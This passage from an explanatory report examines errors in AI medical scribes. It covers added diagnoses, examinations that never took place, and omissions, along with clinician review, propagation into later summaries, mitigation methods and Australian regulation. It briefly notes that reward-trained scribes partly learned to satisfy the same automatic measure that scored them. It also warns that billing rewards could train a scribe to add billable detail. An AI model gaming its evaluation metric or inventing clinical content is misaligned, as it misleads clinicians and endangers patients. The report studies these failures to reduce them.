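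The emergency clinicians typed fewer characters with the scribe but spent about as long editing. They may have used the time saved on typing to check the draft, but the logs record only that they were working on the note, not whether they were comparing it with what they remembered.

Checking an AI draft thoroughly can take as much time as the draft saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI drafts of reports on 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the text, but the work took as long as before because they still had to verify all of it. Research on 146,000 online conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that doctors may even spend longer editing an AI reply to a patient than they would need to write one.

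A scribe can still save doctors time when they review its drafts carefully, because reading a note is faster than typing one. But if a hospital expects doctors to use the saved time to see more patients, they have less time to check drafts.

### Why a typical addition is easy to miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and look less hard for evidence that it is wrong. Medical Economics reports that Australia's Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned of it in 2025 guidance on scribes. Users may stop checking a tool's output if it is usually right.

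At Davis, only about one assessed note in 40 contained a hallucination that the doctor rated as a serious or imminent risk. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would meet one roughly every two days, and would read dozens of drafts in between without finding anything as bad. Her attention would plausibly drift, but the editing studies don't test this. They would have to show that the same doctor catches fewer errors after a long run of good drafts, or misses errors in an AI draft that she would notice in a colleague's.

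How plausible an error looks probably also affects whether the doctor catches it. If the software turns Ms Hart's ibuprofen into a chemotherapy drug, the doctor can see that something is wrong without remembering the call. But "sensitive to light during attacks" fits the other symptoms and appears where a doctor would expect it, so she can reject it only by remembering that nobody mentioned light or by going back to the recording.

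She may also misremember the visit. A doctor who examines most patients with headaches could easily believe that she examined this one. If she suspected migraine, the word "Migraine" would match her thinking, and she might forget that she had told the patient it was too early to say. These are reasonable guesses about how people read, not results from a test of scribe notes.

There is some indirect evidence that reviewers find plausible additions harder to catch than wrong words. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, while a language model can add a whole sentence that makes sense. The medical students who checked summaries for Hegselmann and colleagues had that harder task, and one or the other often missed an error. A direct comparison would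 give the same reviewers notes containing both kinds of error.

#### Additions and omissions

Automatic checkers have more trouble finding omissions than additions, and Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, expect the same of clinicians. Yet the Davis doctors reported more omissions than hallucinations, so doctors can notice missing content when a form includes a question about it. Without a separate count of the errors in those notes, we can't tell which kind of error the doctors missed more often.

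*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers a hint from a different task, replying to patients. Clinicians had used 132 of 1,570 AI-drafted replies and discarded the rest. An automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to avoid the worse drafts. But a few kinds of omission were slightly more common in the replies they used. For example, failing to direct the patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common, though that amounts to only one or two of the 132 replies, too few to support a conclusion.

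Doctors may also be more willing to cut text from a reply than from a note. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors correcting AI answers to patients' questions made 63 deletions and 43 additions. In the emergency department notes, doctors added about eight words for every word they deleted. But the doctors editing replies deleted redundant details, so their deletions don't show that they were good at finding invented ones.

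### What a second model does with a signed error

Software increasingly reads the record as well as writing it, so an addition that survives review can end up in a later summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with "diagnostic overcall", their term for a possible diagnosis that nothing else in the record supports. In their example, a clinician mentions that a cancer might have returned only because the patient keeps asking, and writes that it is unlikely. A model may take the mention to mean that the clinician is seriously considering a recurrence.

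Liu and colleagues used records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research collection that predates language models. The procedure had five steps:

1. They chose a diagnosis that was absent from the record. A "related" diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and an "unrelated" one rarely does.
2. A language model reworded a passage from one of the notes without changing its meaning. The record with this passage was the control.
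3. The model then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an unconfirmed possibility.
4. A second model summarised the hospital stay twice, once from each version of the record.
5. The diagnosis counted as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

The control matters because a model might produce the same diagnosis by itself. It also means both versions contained AI wording, so the wording alone can't explain the result.

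The second model carried forward 24.6% of the related diagnoses (95% interval 16.8% to 32.4%) and 16.1% of the unrelated ones (10.9% to 22.2%). The difference could be due to chance. The model almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated none as confirmed in the main test.

The second model followed its instructions to write only from the notes, add no diagnoses and preserve any hedging. Its summary accurately reflected a record that was wrong, so a checker that compared the two would find support for the diagnosis and pass it.

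General quality scores did not detect the problem either. Liu and colleagues compared these scores 70 times, covering six models and a second set of insertions. Only two comparisons showed a detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One extra possibility in a long summary hardly affects an overall score, even if it matters to the patient.

#### Which models passed it on?

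The rates for the other five models that Liu and colleagues scored ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records carried forward the most unsupported diagnoses. They may have retained more of what the notes contained. If so, hospitals can't rely on a better summariser to filter out earlier errors, because it may preserve more of them.

Shorter insertions also seemed less likely to be carried forward. When a different language model wrote the insertions, they were typically five or six words long instead of 16, and the main summariser carried forward only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Insertions of similar length were carried forward at similar rates whichever model wrote them, although the groups were small. A brief "possible migraine" might therefore be less likely to reach the summary than a sentence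 explaining why migraine remains a concern.

#### The clinician's review

A clinician on the team examined 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered records. The clinician agreed with the automatic check in 22 pairs on whether the diagnosis had carried forward, but judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses unsupported. Most of the others were reasonable given the record, partly because the search for absent diagnoses could miss one that the notes described in different words.

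Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses carried forward, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. So hedging doesn't make an unsupported diagnosis harmless, because a doctor who reads "possible" may order a test to rule it out. This is one clinician's judgement about seven cases, and the clinician was also an author.

The team chose the 24 pairs so that the automatic evaluator had marked half of them as carried forward, so seven out of 14 shouldn't be read as a 50% rate. The larger experiment gives better estimates, even though some of its insertions weren't true errors. In the clinician's sample, three of the ten doubtful insertions carried forward, so there is no sign that they inflated the rate, but the sample is tiny.

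#### From inserted errors to real records

The experiment starts with an error already in the record, so it shows what may happen after review fails but doesn't measure how often review fails. The insertions were also artificial. About 95% used the official title of a diagnosis code word for word, which clinicians rarely do. Real additions may be easier or harder for a model to pick up.

Each error appeared in only one note, and Liu and colleagues tested a single round of summarising. In a hospital, clinicians copy text from old notes into new ones, so the same unsupported diagnosis might appear several times. A summariser might then be more likely to include it, but the experiment didn't test this. All the models had public weights and ran locally, so the results may not apply to the most capable commercial ones.

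In a separate test, the team added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the record. When these made up half of the text, the final summary contained about five more claims than when copied human notes filled the same space, and the clinician's own summary supported a smaller share of its claims. Rewording the copied notes with AI made almost no difference, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style. Some of the extra claims may have been true details that the clinician left out. The effect was modest, about half the size of the variation between repeated runs of the same summary.

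### Harm to patients

Errors in clinical documents have led to the wrong treatment before. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe two cases involving older speech recognition software. In one, it wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In the other, it recorded the wrong location for a tumour, and surgeons operated on the wrong site.

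These were transcription errors, not additions by a language model, but they show that people can act on a false statement in a medical document. "No vascular flow" is an ordinary clinical phrase, so a reader could tell that it was wrong only by knowing what the doctor had said or by looking at the patient again. The same is true of many additions.

MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* provides much weaker evidence about AI scribes. It relays an anonymous account from a patient on medical leave, who wrote that errors in AI notes had led to scrutiny of their record and made it harder to arrange short-term disability cover. The patient said other clinicians had copied the errors into later notes. Nobody has verified the account, but such copying is a known problem with electronic records. A patient in that position would have to get every copy corrected, because changing the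 original note doesn't change the later ones.

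## What reduces additions, and at what cost?

Because an addition can spread to later records, it is better to keep it out of the draft. Developers can change the model, its instructions or the layout of the note. They can also show the clinician the evidence for each line, run a second pass over the draft, or require the clinician to confirm that she has read the draft. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, nearly always on mock consultations or stored records. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same deployed scribe with and without one of these remedies.

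### Instructions

Asgari and colleagues tested 18 set-ups as they tried to improve the prompts in their company's product. Each row of the table compares two set-ups, with 25 notes from each.

| Change | Major unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific prompt and template | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Listing the facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
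| Style rules and fixed headings for notes in a structured data format | 4 → 3 (major and minor together) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

In the first row, both prompts banned content that the transcript didn't mention and let the model write "[NOT MENTIONED]". The earlier prompt also warned that every decision was "life or death". The later prompt replaced that warning with narrower rules: examination findings had to be signs, not symptoms; the assessment had to include the diagnosis the physician had identified; and every problem on the list needed a status, which could be "unknown".

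Asgari and colleagues credit the improvement to the structured prompt, the style rules and the "unknown" option. But they changed the template and several rules at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. The fall from four major unsupported sentences to one is also too small to rely on, because if both prompts produced such errors at the same rate, five errors would split at least this unevenly three times in eight. The fall in major omissions is harder to attribute to chance. Compared with the product's original prompt, the new one produced fewer omissions but slightly more unsupported sentences, most of them minor. Rewriting the prompts therefore most clearly improved completeness.

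Unsupported sentences increased when the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from that list. Major ones rose from 4 to 25, and minor ones from 5 to 29. A likely reason is that the model no longer had the conversation to work from when it wrote the note, so any mistake in the list went into the note, and a fact could lose the context that qualified it. Another new method, which built customised notes from a template, also increased major unsupported sentences and minor omissions compared with the best prompt in the first row.

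*FactsR* (2025) reports a better result from a similar idea. Its system extracts facts during the consultation, refines them repeatedly and lets the clinician correct them. The notes were more complete and concise than those of a conventional scribe and stayed well grounded in the conversation. Simulated clinician corrections improved them further. So a list of facts can help if someone checks it before the model writes from it, although this result mainly concerns completeness.

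Prompting a model to be complete can increase additions. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, revised a prompt three times, mostly to reduce omissions, and tested each version on one simulated ward round. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, omissions fell from 31.6% of the items on the physicians' checklist to 18.0%, while additions rose from 0.55% to 1.2%. With another model, one revision cut omissions from 24.3% to 15.1% but raised additions from 1.2% to 3.5%. A third model omitted more after the first revision than before it. These results are only suggestive because they come from a single case, and a prompt tuned on one model may not help another much.

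### A precise instruction applied to Ms Hart's call

In the study of science summaries, a general request for accuracy backfired. A more precise instruction names the additions to avoid and gives the model something else to write. For Ms Hart's call, it might read:

1. Record a diagnosis only if the clinician states one. If the clinician says the cause is unknown, write that.
2. Keep every "may", "possibly" and "if". Record a plan as a plan and an option as an option.
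3. Under Objective, record only what the clinician reports finding during this consultation.
4. Record what the patient says she does or feels, without naming a symptom it might indicate.
5. Include only the tests, referrals and advice that somebody mentions.
6. If the conversation does not supply the content of a field, write "not stated".

A model that followed these rules could produce this note:

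> Subjective: Left-sided headaches for three weeks, two or three a week, usually gone by morning. Goes to bed with the curtains shut. Occasional nausea. No visual disturbance. Takes ibuprofen 400 mg when a headache starts; no other medicines.
>
> Objective: Not stated.
>
> Assessment: Headaches; too early to tell the cause.
>
> Plan: Blood test and blood pressure check next week; reception to ring with a time. Headache diary. To call at once if a headache is sudden and severe.

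The note no longer contains any of the five additions, and it now includes the doctor's remark about the cause, which had been omitted. It mentions the curtains instead of sensitivity to light. A colleague who reads this can still suspect migraine, and can see that this is her own inference.

A strict rule leaves out nothing important here because the doctor said everything that mattered. If she had suspected migraine but not said so, the Assessment would contain only "Not stated", and she would have to fill it in. Even a precise rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one of the revision experiments below, the prompt explicitly banned invented medicines, but invented medicines increased.

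### Fields for the unknown and a place for suggestions

The census of commercial scribes found products filling gaps with specific names, dates and findings. A field that accepts "not stated" gives the model a correct way to complete the form. If Ms Hart's note had an "Allergies" heading, "not stated" would also show the doctor that she had not asked about allergies.

A field marked "not discussed" is false if the scribe missed the discussion. In one consultation in the census, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note omitted the patient's allergy status. If the software had written "allergies not discussed", it would have turned an omission into a false statement about the clinician. "Not stated" carries some of the same risk. In the chest-pain consultation where the answer was inaudible, the most useful entry would have been "allergies: asked, answer inaudible".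 The census doesn't show whether such fields work in practice.

One of Asgari and colleagues' better prompts avoided the problem differently, by telling the model to leave out any section the transcript had no information for. This makes the note shorter, but the reader can't tell whether a missing topic never came up or the scribe missed it.

A labelled box for suggestions would keep inferences about diagnosis and treatment separate from the note. Ms Hart's scribe could write "Suggested by the software, not stated by the clinician: migraine" in the box, and the doctor could move the word into the Assessment if she agreed, so her colleagues would know whose judgement it was. But the box is one more thing to read, it may steer the doctor towards the software's guess, and the label could disappear when someone copies the text into another document. No published test of such a box on scribe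 notes seems to exist.

A note format with no place for a diagnosis prevents invented diagnoses, but it also leaves out the reason for the plan. Scribe A had the fewest findings per note in the census, but about 40% of its findings were omissions of diagnoses the clinician had stated, which Fox and colleagues attribute to its note format. The reviewing panel rated nearly all of these omissions as highly important.

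### Links to the evidence

A scribe can link each sentence in a note to the passage of the conversation that supports it. In Ms Hart's original draft, "Migraine" would link to the doctor's remark that it was too early to tell, and the neurological examination would have nothing to link to. The doctor could check both without searching the recording. Links don't reveal omissions unless the software also marks the parts of the conversation left out of the note.

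Tests of links have used other kinds of documents, and they don't measure how many additions a doctor would catch. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked a language model's answers about documents using precisely chosen evidence, passages from an ordinary search, or no evidence. They judged that the precise evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. When they had no evidence, or search results that didn't explain the answer, they often went back to searching for keywords.

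One participant found evidence more trustworthy when its keywords matched the question and the answer. Relying on matching keywords would be risky when a summary reports a plan as already carried out, such as "Blood test taken", because the passage describing the plan contains the same keywords.

The layout of the links seems to matter as well. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) split summaries into single claims, linked each to its evidence and labelled it supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. People verified claims more accurately and efficiently with a spatial layout than with a plain list. But the list also had citations and access to the sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether links are better than none. For scribes, the obvious test would be to plant additions in draft notes, then give some doctors links and others only the transcript.

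Checking links also takes time that doctors may not have. A doctor with about a minute left after reading the note can open only a few links, and would do best to start with those for the diagnosis, the examination and the plan.

### A second pass that removes claims

Another remedy is to give a model the source and its own draft and ask it to correct the draft. Asgari and colleagues tried this, including on a deliberately bad note, but their article gives no error counts for this method. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) does report error counts. In that study, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B turned doctors' accounts of hospital stays into summaries for patients, then revised them with or without help from a hallucination detector.

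The detector marks suspicious text, the model rewrites it, and the two steps repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a limit. One detector was MedCAT, which matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source. The other was a language model with a prompt based on annotation guidelines. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted the errors and rated the summaries' quality. The table also includes two kinds of training, discussed below.

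| Method | Unsupported facts | Contradicted facts | Total | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Second pass, no detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Second pass, MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Second pass, prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| Training on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Training to prefer corrected summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

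Without a detector, the second pass removed most of the contradictions but increased the unsupported facts from 21 to 29. Unsupported statements about medicines rose from one to six. The prompt included instructions not to invent or infer any diagnoses, medicines, procedures or dates. It also included an instruction to add any important information that was missing, and the model may have invented some of what it added.

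Even with MedCAT, the revised summaries contained slightly more unsupported facts than the first drafts, although they had fewer errors overall. Only the prompted detector reduced both kinds of error, and its reduction in unsupported facts, from 21 to 17, is small enough to be chance. A second pass therefore needs a good detector, and even then the evidence that it removes additions is still weak.

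The clinicians rated every revised version as more relevant than the first draft, so the second pass doesn't seem to have removed what readers needed. But relevance ratings don't directly measure omissions. Across the three second passes, relevance scores fell as the number of unsupported facts fell. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the second pass removed some useful content along with the errors.

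### A second pass that adds claims

*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Coverage-Directed Revision, which uses a second pass for the opposite purpose, to add what the draft left out. A language model lists the medical concepts in the transcript and the passages that mention them. The software then compares the list with the draft, and for each missing concept a model must add a sentence that the passage supports. Because the revision happens after the draft is written, a hospital could in principle add it to a scribe it already uses.

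Hossain and colleagues tested it on 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated consultations. They measured recall, the share of the clinician's own note that the AI note also contained, and precision, the share of the AI note that the clinician's note supported. Recall rose in every test, by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points when they compared individual claims, but precision fell in every test. For the rehabilitation sessions, average precision fell from 26.3% to 22.0%.

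Precision can fall even if the method adds no false content, because therapists write short notes and leave out much of what happened. Hossain and colleagues therefore had a language model compare the new claims with the transcripts. Across three models, the second pass added 4,703 claims, and the transcripts supported 75% of them. The remaining quarter may be inventions, or the judging model may have missed the evidence in a long transcript, and the study can't separate the two.

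That quarter comes to nearly 1,200 claims over 135 notes, or almost nine per note. Unless the judge was wrong about every claim it rejected, unsupported content rose. By the study's estimate, the method recovered about one claim per note that the therapist had considered worth writing down. Some of the other additions may be useful, but the doctor or therapist has to read about 35 new claims per note and decide which are true.

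The instruction to add something for every supported item is probably part of the problem, but Hossain and colleagues found that with a softer instruction the model tends to return the draft almost unchanged. The next step would be to run a detector on the new sentences alone, since the passages that should support them are already available. Hossain and colleagues considered using their list of concepts as the filter, but it covered only 8% to 15% of the concepts in the therapists' notes and would have removed many true claims.

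### Training for faithfulness

Training can make a model less likely to write an addition in the first place. Seethakantha and colleagues paired each first draft with a corrected version from the second pass. They then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to make the corrected version more likely and the first draft less likely. They used the detector to choose the corrections, so no clinician had to label the training pairs.

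The trained model wrote 7 unsupported facts, down from 21 before training. It writes each summary in a single pass, without a detector to check it. Relevance rose, but contradicted facts stayed at 8. That matters if plans recorded as already carried out count as contradicted facts, and "blood test taken" probably would. The copy trained to imitate doctors' summaries wrote 50 unsupported facts, consistent with the earlier evidence that such summaries teach a model to add facts. GPT-5, with no special training, wrote 36 unsupported or contradicted facts in total, so using a more capable model was not enough by itself.

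Errors fell from 26 to 13 in a smaller version of Llama but only from 15 to 13 in Google's Gemma 3 4B. A single clinician counted the errors for both models. Seethakantha and colleagues also report the best of the versions they trained, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

A model that learns only to avoid unsupported claims could succeed by writing very little. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, prevent this by rewarding completeness as well. Their work, at the health software company Oracle Health, uses the formula

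reward = 10 × 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where P is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and R is the share of the conversation's relevant facts that the note contains. Suppose that Ms Hart's call contains 16 relevant facts. A note that says only "Headache diary" has a P of 1 and an R of 1/16, so it earns about 1.2 points out of 10. A long note full of guesses would score well on R but badly on P.

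For each training conversation, the model writes three notes, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In one set of test conversations, the supported share rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and the share of facts covered from 64.6% to 69.2%. In simulated consultations from another collection, the supported share rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and the share of facts covered from 65.2% to 69.7%. Additions and omissions both fell, which shows that reducing one doesn't always increase the other.

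These gains partly reflect the model learning to satisfy the test, because Jhaveri and colleagues used the same automatic measure to reward the model and to evaluate the results. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 found fewer unsupported statements in the notes written after training, but it chose the notes from before and after training about equally often for factual accuracy. *ASCRIBE* (2026) applies similar rewards to small models that write notes in Thai and can run on a hospital's own computers.

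The same method could also increase additions. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that developers could include billing preferences in the reward. Rewarding billable detail could train a scribe to add it, unless the penalty for unsupported claims outweighed the reward.

### Mandatory confirmation of review

The last remedy is for doctors to review the finished draft. OntarioMD, one of the bodies involved in choosing scribes for the province's doctors, issued guidelines for this review. But according to the Auditor General of Ontario, no sign-off feature required doctors to confirm that they had done it. The Auditor General recommended that vendors add one. In its reply, Supply Ontario agreed, but it committed only to working out with vendors whether future purchases could include mandatory confirmation. It made no such commitment for the 20 products it had already approved.

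Asking doctors to confirm that they have checked a note might make some of them stop and read it, and it would record who accepted the text. It can't show that they read carefully, since a doctor in a hurry can tick a box in a second. In the audit, the Auditor General did not accept the vendors' signed statements about their test notes as sufficient without a live demonstration. A doctor's statement that she has checked a note is likewise weak evidence.

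The effect of mandatory confirmation on additions and omissions is unknown. A stricter version could require doctors to confirm specific entries, such as the diagnosis, the examination and each new prescription, and to say whether anything is missing. The doctors at Davis reported both additions and omissions when prompted by a form. But these checks would take longer than ticking a box, and after a few hundred notes they might become just as automatic.

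### How strict should a scribe be?

The most common drawback of making these tools stricter is that they omit more, so it helps to compare the likely harm of additions and omissions. Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of additions and 16.7% of omissions were major. At those rates, a remedy that removes ten additions reduces the number of major errors as long as it causes no more than 26 new omissions.

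The same calculation can favour a less strict model. Verma and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on five simulated ward rounds. Omissions fell from 21.6% of checklist items to 9.3%, and additions rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, though the rise could be due to chance. Each case had about 100 items, so the newer model left out about 12 fewer per note and added two or three more. At Asgari's severity rates, that is about two fewer major omissions for one more major addition. Intensive care may have different rates, and Verma's raters judged that most of the errors carried little or no risk of harm.

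An average also doesn't show which content was deleted. Deleting a guess about caffeine from Ms Hart's note does her no harm, but deleting a diagnosis the doctor stated could affect her care. A strict scribe should therefore check where each statement came from, but readily include anything the clinician said.

Some of a note's content can't come from the conversation. In the rehabilitation sessions Hossain and colleagues studied, over half of what therapists wrote had no support in the transcript, because they had watched the patient walk or felt how much help the patient needed. A scribe that keeps to the transcript has to leave those parts of the note empty. The therapist can describe her observations aloud during the session or type them afterwards, but both take some of the time the software was meant to save.

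## Where do regulators and AI developers draw the line?

How much a scribe may add is partly a legal question. In some countries, software that suggests diagnoses can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need approval to sell it. Software that only writes up the visit usually doesn't count as one. Australia has published the clearest test for telling the two apart.

### Australia's test

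Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), treats a scribe as administrative if it only turns a consultation into a written record, "without adding new clinical content or suggestions" that the health professional did not explicitly state. Summarising the visit, drafting a letter and sorting facts under headings are administrative tasks. A scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, decides which patients are most urgent, or generates clinical conclusions.

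The maker of a device has to meet safety and performance requirements. Unless the device is exempt, it must also be on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before anyone supplies it.

One product can have both administrative and medical functions, so the TGA assesses them separately. The table paraphrases three of its comparisons.

| Function | Administrative | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
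| Referral letters | Passes on what the practitioner has already stated or documented | Adds suggestions about diagnosis or treatment |
| Medical coding | Assigns codes for information already documented in the visit | Generates diagnostic conclusions or recommendations from the codes |
| AI "insights" | Organises or summarises existing information | Generates diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up that the practitioner had not identified |

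Suppose Ms Hart's doctor later refers her to a neurologist. A letter that lists her symptoms and the planned blood test is administrative, but if the software adds "probable migraine, please consider preventive treatment", it is performing a medical function. The same distinction applies to coding. The scribe can suggest the code for headache because the doctor used that word, but deducing migraine from the symptoms goes further than the TGA's administrative example allows.

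The line is harder to apply when software chooses what to include in a summary. In one of the TGA's examples, a scribe drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record, and remains administrative partly because it does not decide what is relevant in that record. But any summary leaves something out, and leaving out a patient's old diagnoses means treating them as less relevant. The TGA's table is more practical because it counts selection as a medical function only when the software uses it to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions.

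### Why a disclaimer does not help

Another of the TGA's examples is a scribe whose maker describes it as a documentation aid. A disclaimer states that it makes no clinical suggestions beyond what came up in the consultation. However, users can request "insights" with the summary, including possible diagnoses, follow-up and treatments. The maker also discusses this feature in its sales or user material.

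The TGA considers this product a medical device. An on-screen warning that insights are not meant to replace a professional's decisions does not change this, because the maker has still built and promoted a feature that suggests them. The TGA also expects makers to prevent foreseeable misuse through design before they resort to warnings. That is sensible for scribes, since a doctor with only a minute to check a note is unlikely to read a warning.

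The TGA also regulates a scribe as a device if it only summarises but its maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis and improving patients' outcomes. Without those claims, the same software is administrative. Legal status is therefore a poor guide to how many additions a scribe makes, because two products could produce identical notes and be classified differently.

### From user reports to enforcement

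The TGA reviewed its rules on medical software in 2024 and published the findings in July 2025. According to the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers said that their scribes only summarised, but users said that scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified. The TGA concluded that such products appeared to be medical devices and that companies might be supplying them illegally. It also heard that some users of AI products checked the output less rigorously after a brief trial period.

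The report gives no rate, and "frequently" may be either the users' word or the TGA's summary of what they said. The report also doesn't distinguish between suggestions from a feature the vendor designed and diagnoses that appeared in an ordinary summary.

The TGA then reviewed the scribes on sale in Australia. It looked for suppliers, explained the rules to them and asked them to provide information voluntarily. *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine's slides from July 2026, lists what the TGA can do about products that break the rules, from warning letters to civil penalties and criminal prosecution. Its stated approach is to start with voluntary compliance and escalate if necessary.

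In early August, Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, told a conference in Sydney that the review had "moved into compliance action". The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the targets are suppliers whose scribes operate as medical devices without approval. Duffy said some products had gained functions beyond their original purpose and some suppliers lacked controls for foreseeable risks. She expected some action could follow within 12 months.

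The TGA has since published the results of the review. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, received 40 responses to its survey, and then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more investigation, and two were unlikely to be devices. The TGA noted that many of these products had started as tools for transcription and paperwork, and some suppliers might not have considered the device rules before.

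The count of eight out of 12 suggests that features for clinical advice are now common in popular scribes. But the review classified functions, whereas the census of commercial scribes and the Ontario tests looked at what the software wrote. The count therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of scribes put unstated diagnoses in their notes, because a doctor may never press a product's insights button. It also doesn't show that the other four products are free of additions.

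### What if nobody intended the diagnosis?

Many of the additions researchers have found were presumably accidental, but the Australian test depends on a product's intended purpose. The TGA judges this from the maker's claims and from how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design, functions, marketing and presentation. Would a scribe with no insights feature be a medical device if it wrote "Migraine" in Ms Hart's note?

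A scribe that makes clinical recommendations is arguably a medical device even if its maker didn't intend it to make them. The TGA states without qualification that a scribe meets the definition if it makes clinical recommendations. In its 2025 report, the TGA also treated what users reported as a sign that scribes were devices, without first establishing that the vendors had intended them to make suggestions. If a scribe regularly fills in the Assessment for the doctor, its users will come to expect this and may rely on it, whatever its maker intended.

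But an occasional error hardly counts as a function of the product. If the scribe adds a diagnosis once in a few hundred notes, a reasonable user would see it as a mistake to delete and would not think the scribe was meant to diagnose headaches. On this reading, the scribe is an administrative product with a defect.

The guidance does not specify how often a defect must occur before it counts as a function. Suppose one note in 200 contains a diagnosis that the doctor never made. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would see one every ten working days and might not worry about it. Across a million consultations, however, the product would add 5,000 such diagnoses. A regulator could estimate the rate by running scribes on recordings with known content, much as Ontario did, but would still have to decide how many additions were too many.

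Relying on intention also gives vendors an incentive not to label the diagnoses their software suggests, even though labelling them is safer for the next reader. A vendor that puts "Suggested by the software: migraine" in a separate box has plainly built a diagnostic feature, while a vendor whose scribe sometimes writes "Migraine" in the Assessment by mistake can argue that it has not.

An exemption for decision-support software reduces this problem. The software's only purpose must be to provide recommendations to health professionals, without replacing their judgement. It must show how it arrived at each recommendation, and it must not analyse data from another medical device. Exempt software does not need to be on the register, but its maker must notify the TGA and meet the other requirements. Since a scribe also writes notes, a vendor would presumably have to claim the exemption for the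 suggestion feature alone. Labelling suggestions and linking them to the evidence would help meet the conditions, but the vendor would still face more regulation than one whose scribe is designed not to make suggestions.

#### Reasonable inference

The TGA's test is much stricter than Augnito's rule in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, which accepts a diagnosis that a trained clinician would reasonably infer. The TGA's description of an administrative scribe excludes such inferences because it depends on what the doctor explicitly stated.

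A vendor that followed Augnito's rule would also find it hard to call the diagnosis an accident, because it would have designed the scribe to make that kind of inference, perhaps with good reason. The doctor would also expect one in the note. Such a scribe would probably count as a medical device in Australia even if every inference were medically sound.

The word "explicitly" makes it hard for the vendor to argue that the diagnosis was the doctor's own because the doctor's orders implied it. It also keeps the rule workable, since each dispute would otherwise depend on what the doctor was thinking.

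The guidance is less consistent about what other people say. Its general rule refers to what the health professional stated, but its example of a summarising scribe refers to anything discussed during the encounter. If Ms Hart had mentioned that her sister suspected migraine, the diagnosis would have been discussed, but the doctor would not have stated it. A faithful note could include the sister's suspicion under Subjective, but moving it to the Assessment would present it as the doctor's conclusion.

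#### What the test does not cover

Even on a generous reading, the test covers only some of the additions in Ms Hart's draft note. "Migraine" is a diagnosis and the caffeine advice is a recommendation, so a feature that produced them would be medical. "Blood test taken" misreports the doctor's own plan and is neither a diagnosis nor a recommendation. "Sensitive to light during attacks" is new clinical content, so a scribe that added it would not fit the description of an administrative product. But it is a symptom, and symptoms are not on the list of things that make a scribe a device.

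The invented neurological examination may be the most dangerous entry, because a colleague could rely on it to rule out a serious cause. It is also the entry that a test of intended purpose handles worst, since no vendor would market a feature for reporting examinations that never took place. Device regulation is therefore better suited to overreach that a vendor has designed than to fabrication. The maker's quality control and the doctor's review matter more for fabrication, whether or not the product counts as a medical device.

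### Britain now exempts summaries

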